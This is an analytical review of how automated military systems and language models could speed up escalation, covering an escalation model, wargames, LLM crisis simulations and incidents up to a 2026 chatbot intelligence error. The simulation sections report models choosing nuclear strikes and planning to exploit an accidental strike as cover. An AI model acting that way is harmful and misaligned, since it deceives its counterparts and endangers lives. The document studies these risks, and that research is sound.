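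In *The Machine Beneath*, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagined how fast automated responses could start a war. In their fictional South China Sea crisis, the United States and China each have a decision aid that recommends strategy but can't fire weapons. China has connected its aid to logistics, satellites and other non-lethal systems, so that preparations begin automatically.

In a hypothetical scenario, a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons sinks after colliding with a fishing boat at 4.35 a.m. Twelve minutes later, the American decision aid reports that Chinese satellites are manoeuvring and that power generation has jumped at railgun sites. American headquarters confer, and at 5.05 the Chinese decision aid detects the extra communications traffic. At 5.15 US leaders order a show of force to deter an attack. The Chinese aid classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends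 striking first, and China's leaders agree at 5.20. Seven seconds later, the American aid warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike, and millions of people are dead by 6.24.

People approve every attack in this story. Their approval adds a few minutes to each step but doesn't make the responses milder, because each side's software counts the other side's precautions as evidence of aggression. The three officers compare the leaders' trust in the aids to a driver's trust in a map application. However, their scenario requires leaders on both sides to accept drastic advice within minutes, and a president who insisted on telephoning Beijing might have stopped the escalation.

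Better displays might help a little. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that a warning system should report what its sensors measured, such as a flash, instead of announcing a missile strike. An officer then has to interpret the flash, which takes time but prompts some thought.

### A simple model of escalation

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each reply comes after a delay *d* and is *k* times as strong as the blow before it. A period *T* has room for *T*/*d* replies. If the first blow has an intensity of 1, the intensity at the end of the period is

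*k*^(*T*/*d*).

If each reply is 10 percent stronger than the last (*k* = 1.1) and the delay is 10 seconds, the intensity rises 304-fold in ten minutes, after 60 replies. A commander who needs three minutes to understand the situation and give an order would step in after 18 replies, when they would be about 5.6 times as strong as the first.

| Strength of each reply (*k*) | Delay (*d*) | Replies in ten minutes | Final intensity |
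|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 seconds | 60 | 304 |
| 1.1 | 5 seconds | 120 | about 93,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 seconds | 60 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 5 minutes | 2 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 2 | 400 |

If each reply is 10 percent weaker than the last, the exchange dies out, and faster machines end it sooner. If each reply is 10 percent stronger but needs five minutes of flight, there is time for only two, and the intensity rises by 21 percent. Faster responses accelerate whatever escalation or decline the response rules produce, so the rules and the physical limits matter as much as the speed.

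The last row represents slow missiles under a rule of massive retaliation, which is roughly the situation in Critch's Flash War v.1a. In that row, the second reply is stronger than the sixtieth quick reply at *k* = 1.1. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, makes the compatible argument that AI is unlikely to be a strategic game changer in isolation and will probably reinforce the destabilising effects of advanced weapons that already exist.

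The four mechanisms affect different parts of the formula. The race to react faster shortens *d*. Fear of a first strike raises *k*, since a commander who expects to lose the swarm may as well use all of it. Because software is kept secret, nobody knows what *k* is. Automation bias makes people less likely to lower *k* once the shooting starts.

In practice each side has its own *k*, and the product of the two determines whether the exchange escalates. If one country answers every blow with 1.2 times the force and the other with 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the intensity by 0.96 and the fighting slowly fades. So one restrained country can sometimes calm an exchange without an agreement. But a little restraint may not be enough. One of the two Amazon booksellers always priced slightly below the other, and the price still rose into the millions.

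### What the model leaves out

Real rules have thresholds. A reply may be too small to trigger a response, which ends the exchange even though *k* was above 1 until then. It may also cross a red line and provoke a response twenty times as large. A smooth curve misses both possibilities, and people who study nuclear war worry about the sudden jump in size.

Ammunition also runs out. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-use drones and the opening attack uses ten. With *k* at 1.1 and a ten-second delay, the salvos grow to some 17 times the size of the first after about five minutes. One side then has too few drones left for a full reply, so the 304-fold rise never happens. This limit is weaker in cyber conflict because copying a program takes almost no resources, although an attacker can still run out of undiscovered flaws to exploit.

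Misperception has the opposite effect. A machine responds to the attack its sensors report, which may differ from the real one. Suppose that both governments choose a cautious *k* of 0.9 but their sensors overestimate every attack by a quarter. Each reply is then 1.125 times as strong as the real attack before it, and after 60 replies the attacks are more than 1,100 times as strong, even though both governments programmed their machines to reply with less force than they received.

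### The case that automation can steady a crisis

Horowitz (2026) argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume states will act against their own interests. He and other writers give several reasons to expect less danger.

One is that automation can buy time. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and software confirms the launch in one minute instead of five, leaders have 14 minutes to think instead of 10. Better surveillance may also reassure a government that no attack is coming. Scharre's example in the Rodriguez interview is the American satellite intelligence that exposed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine. He adds that drones have helped to keep the front lines there static, because neither army can gather its forces unseen. (Russia invaded anyway, so visibility can prevent a surprise without preventing a war.)

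Even an automated retaliation system can be meant to calm a crisis. The Soviet Union reportedly built one called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the General Staff gave no order to halt, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites former Soviet officers who said it was meant to relieve pressure on their leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

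Governments could use the extra time to think, or they could lose it by building forces that react sooner. Whether they keep it also depends on which error they fear more. According to the same work, American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack. A warning system built to miss nothing will usually raise more false alarms. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train any such system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones.

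A stronger argument, from Horowitz, is that the more a government trusts its second-strike forces, the weapons it could still use after absorbing a nuclear attack, the less it needs risky automation. He also doubts that AI will soon make these forces easy to destroy. An attacker would have to find nearly every mobile launcher and submarine at about the same time and hit them before they moved, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Finding submarines would be hard because underwater drones have limited battery life and communication under water is slow.

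But a government that wrongly thinks its submarines are exposed may still delegate authority or raise alert levels. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted by automation because they feel more vulnerable. Secure nuclear forces also do not protect two drone swarms in the same strait. A clash between them might stay limited, or an automated attack might hit a command network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns of the second possibility, in which a fast conventional fight leads to a slower and much worse one.

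It may also matter that nobody dies when a machine is lost. In 2011 a US stealth drone came down in Iran, which kept it. The US government would have found the incident much harder to let pass if a pilot had been on board. Some supporters of autonomous weapons go further and argue that a machine can wait before returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

Altmann and Sauer report this hope but see more danger in governments taking more risks when they stand to lose machines rather than people. They quote Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. Both effects could be real, in which case unmanned weapons would lower *k* in the model while making the first blow more likely. The fact that a machine has no fear of being destroyed is also not very reassuring if the commander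 who programs it is afraid of losing the whole swarm.

Finally, states have good reasons to keep control. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, stresses that militaries want weapons that work and leaders don't like to have their options limited. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, because the risk of machines shooting their own side gives any military an incentive to keep people involved.

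That incentive seems strongest for nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that states will accept more autonomy in conventional forces, where most flash war scenarios begin. Horowitz also makes an exception for autocrats. Their desire for central control is a reason not to delegate to machines, but they often distrust their soldiers, and a machine can't join a coup or refuse an order.

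To reconcile the two sides of the debate, Horowitz proposes that trust in a military technology passes through three stages. At first people expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, so they may reject tools that could catch a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. On this view, the danger is greatest if enthusiasm leads a military to field a system that still has serious faults.

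The theory is plausible but has very little data behind it. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* acknowledges a similar lack of historical data but defends forecasting because defence planners have always had to predict how rivals will respond.

The third stage may also be hard to reach. Drivers learn the limits of a map application because they use it every day and notice when it is wrong. Crises between nuclear powers are rare, so users can become overconfident in a decision aid that has performed well through years of peace.

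## Wargames and experiments with people and language models

In a wargame, players control rival governments or armed forces in an invented crisis, and researchers study their decisions. Nobody has fought a flash war, so wargames and surveys are the nearest thing to experimental evidence about one. Most of that evidence is about whether players choose to escalate on their turn, and very little is about machines that respond to each other within seconds.

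### RAND's wargame with machines on every side

The wargame closest to the idea of a flash war appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by RAND, a US policy research institute. In the scenario, China is the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All of them have AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

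Wong recalled that the machines in the game escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared or even noticed. But the fighting killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature." Tension seems to have jumped at a threshold rather than risen smoothly, and governments may tolerate losing machines until someone dies.

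Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine can itself be a threat, which gives players a reason to automate besides winning a fight faster. But RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm things down.

The main weakness is that this was one exploratory game. Without a second version with slower machines, nobody can separate the effect of speed from the effect of the scenario or the players. In a tabletop game, the machines' behaviour presumably comes from the designers' rules or an umpire's judgment, so some of the escalation reflects what the designers already believed. The game is more useful as a source of ideas, such as treating autonomy settings as signals, than as a measure of how likely a flash war is.

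The Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution later ran a tabletop game about how uncrewed vehicles can avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such encounters even if China refused to. This is informed advice on preventing collisions, but the game doesn't show how the two sides' machines would behave.

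### Do automated threats work better?

RAND's players treated autonomy as a way to look determined, and a survey experiment suggests that it can work that way. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked members of the UK parliament and the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

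A threat that would be suicidal to carry out is easier to believe once no leader can reconsider it, as in Critch's first flash war story. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use such a threat to protect a conquest, whereas the Soviet Perimeter system was defensive.

Including sitting politicians is a strength, because they are much closer than the general public to the people who would decide. But respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and they considered a single threat in a single crisis. The experiment also measures only whether the target gives way, so it stops where a flash war would start. A target that gives way once may automate its own threats before the next crisis. If automated threats work, both sides have a reason to adopt them, and each side's safety then depends on the other's sensors.

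In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with comparable effects. This is mildly reassuring about cyber conflict, as long as people make the decision. An automated defence whose response depended only on the damage would treat both kinds of attack the same way, and one that hacked back within seconds would act before the public had heard of the attack.

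### The first simulations with language models

In 2023 the Pentagon was testing five language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for military planning, and researchers began to ask how such models would behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one model in charge of eight invented countries, each with a short history and goals loosely based on a real state. Each run lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. On each turn, the model wrote down private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (one neutral, one opening with an invasion and one opening with a cyberattack).

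These are the averages for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per run | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

Most models have small nuclear percentages, but a country takes many actions in two weeks, so GPT-3.5's 0.21 percent amounts to more than one nuclear action in an average run that starts without a crisis. GPT-4-Base ended its reasoning for one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." This model is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

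The escalation score is harder to interpret. Rivera and colleagues gave each peaceful action −2 points, military posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A country therefore needs two peaceful actions to cancel one act of posturing, so an average above zero doesn't mean much. In the table, GPT-4 also scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 Chat, even though GPT-4 never used violence and Llama 2 Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. The team also tried two other scales, but the counts of violent and nuclear actions are better evidence because they don't depend on any scale.

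Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the start in every scenario, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. In some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in these jumps.

The main weakness of Rivera and colleagues' study is that its "neutral" scenario already contained sources of conflict. One country, Orange, wants to expand to its historic borders "by all available means," and several others distrust each other from the start. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study models without conflicting goals, and call their results an illustrative proof of concept.

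They also had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models playing the same game. The 214 human players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a crisis between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

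GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for GPT-4o it was nine. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. These results don't support a simple claim that models are more warlike than people.

The models were poor at imitating individual people. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, which is a serious fault in software meant to simulate arguments among officials. The human teams made much the same choices whether the briefing described the AI weapon as accurate or inaccurate.

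This game measured two separate judgments and could not produce an escalation spiral, because no opponent was playing and a team's decisions in the first move had no effect on what happened in the second.

### The King's College London crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play multi-turn games against each other. The two players in each game led fictional nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

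Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities, and saw a description of each but not its numerical value. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

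At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a limited strike on a military target, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of a strategic attack on cities occurred in 76 percent. The models behaved quite differently from one another, as the shares of each model's own 14 games show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won open-ended games | Won deadline games |
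|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Payne had built in a 5 to 15 percent chance that any nuclear-level action would be one to three steps more severe than the player intended. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the simulation turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

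Only the player who had the accident knew it was one. The rules allowed that player to say so in public, but Payne quotes models that planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead. Claude, for example, reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accident for part of a calculated strategy, which would provide cover for its next, deliberate step. People might do the same, but these examples suggest that two automated systems may not clear up a mistake between themselves.

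No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took, in about 7 percent of choices, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. By contrast, the British respondents who read about an automated Russian threat were more inclined to give in, though the two designs are too different for a direct comparison.

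GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games, it was so restrained that its rivals easily beat it. With a deadline approaching, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of the games. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may not be safe in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario.

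Payne acknowledges that the differences between models are based on few games, 21 in total. GPT-5.2's record of no wins in open-ended play comes from four games against other models. No people played under the same rules, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation a human leader would have avoided. Newer versions have also replaced all three models.

### Did the game cause the escalation?

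Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that these results come from the texts the models were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. To maintain deterrence, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn from the exaggerated statements but not from the private doubts.

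In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of the objectives the game gives them. The two analysts, from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons.

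The result is striking, but the experiment was very small, with three versions and a few runs of each. League and Dawson admit that their games differed from Payne's in two ways, the goals and the free choice of moves, and that they don't know which made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing one factor at a time. This would be inexpensive and seems the obvious next step.

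An older result supports their suspicion about goals. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulations with and without three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. The priorities made the models more aggressive, even though one was to avoid escalation. With them, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose the more cautious rules for holding fire.

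Payne's games encourage escalation much more strongly. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, both sides are told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, they are told that backing down would cause allies to defect. The rules also reward escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards whichever side escalated further, and a side wins outright once it has gained enough. Strategic threats have little effect on territory until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, which rewards the player who uses one first. The models didn't see the formulas, but they could see territory change hands after each turn. Under these rules, it is not so surprising that no model made concessions.

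Payne responds to the charge of priming, but mainly to the claim that the Cold War setting steered the models. All three models played both sides and received the same descriptions, yet they behaved very differently, so the setting did not dictate the outcome. The setting and rules could still have pushed every model towards escalation, each by a different amount.

The best evidence for Payne is a less noticed game in which GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against a copy of itself. Neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one was slowly losing territory throughout. (This must be the only one of the 21 games without nuclear use.) So the rules don't force anyone to escalate. The early simulations also support this, because GPT-4-Base constantly used nuclear weapons in scenarios where GPT-4 never did.

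Both the model and the game clearly affect the results. The 95 percent figure probably reflects the crises Payne designed more than how often a model would use nuclear weapons in general. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations with more concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The model received military doctrine and historical cases and had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. It tended to use nuclear weapons first when defeat in the region looked imminent, and the strikes were usually limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay gives no rates, so his results can only be compared roughly with Payne's.

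Rivera and colleagues have a good answer to complaints about the goals they gave their models, since any real military would also give its models goals and background. On this view, the models' sensitivity to objectives is itself a finding. A model that behaves sensibly when a general tests it in a quiet scenario could give very different advice once it is told to win.

Others object that the whole set-up is unrealistic. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine or blindly follow its advice. This argument is persuasive for nuclear launch but less so for the many smaller decisions that come before it, where Rivera and colleagues see a danger of automation bias.

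### Turns, deadlines and machine speed

These simulations test whether a player who has just been attacked responds with more force or less. In the simple model of escalation, this is *k*, the strength of each reply. None of the simulations varies *d*, the delay before each side reacts.

GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26 over the 14 simulated days, or roughly 7 percent a day. If each turn had taken ten seconds instead of a day, the same rise would have taken a little over two minutes. But the experiment does not show that the model would make the same choices at that pace. Its sensor data on the last attack might still be unclear when the next decision was due, and it would have no time to write out its reasoning before deciding.

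Payne's deadlines limit the number of turns but not the time allowed for each one, so a model with two turns left can deliberate as long as it did at the start. The deadlines create pressure to act, because waiting could mean losing. That pressure matters in a flash war too, but it differs from having too little time to think.

Payne's games also leave out the reaction, because both sides move simultaneously. Each side has to guess what the other will do this turn and learns the answer only after committing to its own move. In the strait, one swarm detects a missile and fires back. Simultaneous moves are a reasonable way to study two presidents in a long crisis, but a poor way to study two programs that respond to each other's last move.

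Other experiments vary something close to speed. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles would fight and did not examine whether the fighting would spread. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This could show how uncertainty about a rival's machines affects human judgment, but the games did not include fighting by the machines.

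A more direct test would connect two automated forces in a simulation, each with its own response rules and imperfect sensors, and run the same clash many times with delays of one second, ten seconds and five minutes. Some runs would include a human supervisor who could stop the fighting, to measure how much damage occurs before the order to stop arrives. Researchers could do this with simple programs, without a language model. The results would show which combinations of rules lead to uncontrolled escalation, and whether a slower pace gives the supervisor enough time.

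The results would still depend on the researchers' guesses about each side's secret software. According to AI Frontiers, rival military systems will probably first interact during a live crisis.

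## Recorded incidents in weapons, decision aids and cyber operations

Military machines have raised false alarms for decades, and people have sometimes acted on them. In the best-documented cases, the fault was in one side's system, and the other side had no machine ready to respond. These incidents are therefore mostly relevant to the false-alarm plot.

| Incident | System | Error | Time to decide | What stopped it | Did a rival machine respond? |
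|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Satellites and a warning computer | Sunlight on clouds taken for five missile launches | Minutes | The duty officer's judgment | No |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Air-defence missile batteries | Friendly jet taken for a missile; a missile track that didn't exist | About a minute in the first case | Nothing; three airmen died | No |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | A cruiser's air defences | Friendly jet taken for a cruise missile | Minutes at most | Nothing; the ship shot down the jet | No |
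| Chinese cargo ship, 2026 | A chatbot | Cargo taken for nuclear-weapons components | Not public, probably hours | Officials who checked the intelligence | No |

### False alarms in missile warning and air defence

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of missile launches. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, who received the alert, reported a malfunction. He told the BBC in 2013 that he felt sure he was right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. He also thought that his colleagues, all career soldiers, would have reported an attack.

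It is less clear that a war would have followed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither superpower would have considered a nuclear launch based on a warning from one system, because ground radars and other sources had to confirm the warning. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. Petrov was one check among several, and nobody knows how well the others would have worked that night.

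On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like theirs, and the Tornado's identification signal wasn't working. Ten days later, another Patriot battery tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness, but nobody ordered them to fire. The battery was set to fire automatically, and its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

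The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later compared these errors with the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a war zone with up to 60 Patriot units, so the batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very reliable system will kill someone.

More than twenty years later the US Navy made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on jets from its own carrier group. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified one of them, a tanker aircraft, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The tanker's crew assumed the Gettysburg's missile was aimed at a Houthi target until it turned towards them.

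Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the mistake built up. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. Some radio calls went unanswered, people aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and two jets appeared on their displays as "unknown". The Navy's investigators blamed, among other things, the crew's false belief that Link 16 and the friend-or-foe identification system were working properly. This differs a little from the Tornado case, where the crew accepted a wrong answer from the machine.

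None of these shootdowns could have escalated in the way a flash war does, because the targets were friendly and their commanders could stop the shooting by radio. If the jets had belonged to a nervous rival, what followed the same error could have been much worse.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

On 18 September 2026, CNN published the clearest case so far of a generative AI error reaching a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

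*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) traces the claim to a chatbot that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

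That second step may have done as much damage as the first. People who see an answer in a chatbot window tend to have some doubt about it, at least if they have used a chatbot before. In the usual format, the same answer looked like a trained analyst's work, and commanders treated it as such.

US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and one other source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked harder at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake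 Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) points out that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The chatbot drew on classified intercepts, so it was presumably a government system; otherwise, the analyst had also committed a serious security breach.

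When CNN's story came out, no US command had confirmed or denied it. Schuler reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

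#### How close did it come to war?

One of CNN's sources said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Headlines around the world repeated the phrase. Feng's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attributes it to CNN's "sources", but it was the opinion of one unnamed person. CNN itself said more cautiously that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. The Maritime Executive says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, but because officials caught the error in time, it describes the result as merely a misuse of resources.

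The calmer reading seems more accurate, partly because a similar dispute in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and China resented the incident for years. The comparison isn't exact, because China agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas in 2026 armed troops would have boarded during a war, perhaps against resistance. Even so, several more things would have had to go wrong before the two countries were fighting, and each would have involved a human decision.

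The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. A chatbot probably makes it easier for one analyst to produce a confident, well-formatted falsehood, and harder for a reader further up the chain to see where the claim came from. Petrov knew that his warning came from a new satellite system, which he distrusted. The officers preparing to board the ship had no similar reason to doubt their information until they looked into it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's advice that a warning system should report a flash instead of a missile strike applies here too. "The manifest lists these items" would have been a safer message than "the ship is carrying nuclear components".

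Research on chatbots suggests that the analyst's mistake was a common one. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes follow the model's answer even when they know it is wrong. This "cognitive surrender", as the researchers call it, is a form of automation bias. It is perhaps stronger than the bias older warning systems produced, because a chatbot can produce fluent explanations and arguments for its answers.

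Shen Yi, a specialist in cyberspace governance at Fudan University, told Feng that the danger arises when speed takes precedence over verification. That is generally true but only partly fits this case, because a boarding takes time to organise and the officials who finally examined the report evidently had enough time to do so. They checked it late because they saw nothing in it that called for an earlier check. CNN's sources described similar earlier errors, and the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. A unit with a shorter deadline might not have checked the report at all.

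### How much autonomy is in use in 2026

Most military AI in 2026 advises people and does not fire weapons. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used more AI in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude searched satellite images, intercepts and other data and flagged possible targets for commanders. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. A single supervisor reviewing every target would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each, but many teams work at once, so each target may have received much longer.

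The Israeli army's use of a decision aid called Lavender in Gaza raised the same concern earlier. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom Lavender had marked as a militant before approving a strike, which would mean that the human in the loop contributed very little. The army disputed the magazine's description and said that analysts examine each target independently.

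After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in 2026, critics suspected that an AI system had chosen the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Sources told CNN that, according to preliminary findings, Central Command had used outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military had missed a note identifying the school. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because a faster supply of targets leaves less time to discover that a file is out of date, even if the software handles every file correctly.

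Weapon autonomy has gone furthest in Ukraine, where it is usually partial. A pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which explains why both armies want the technology.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A person chooses the target area, and a small group of drones, typically three, coordinate with one another to set when each will strike. A few months earlier, Ukraine's military intelligence had reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself.

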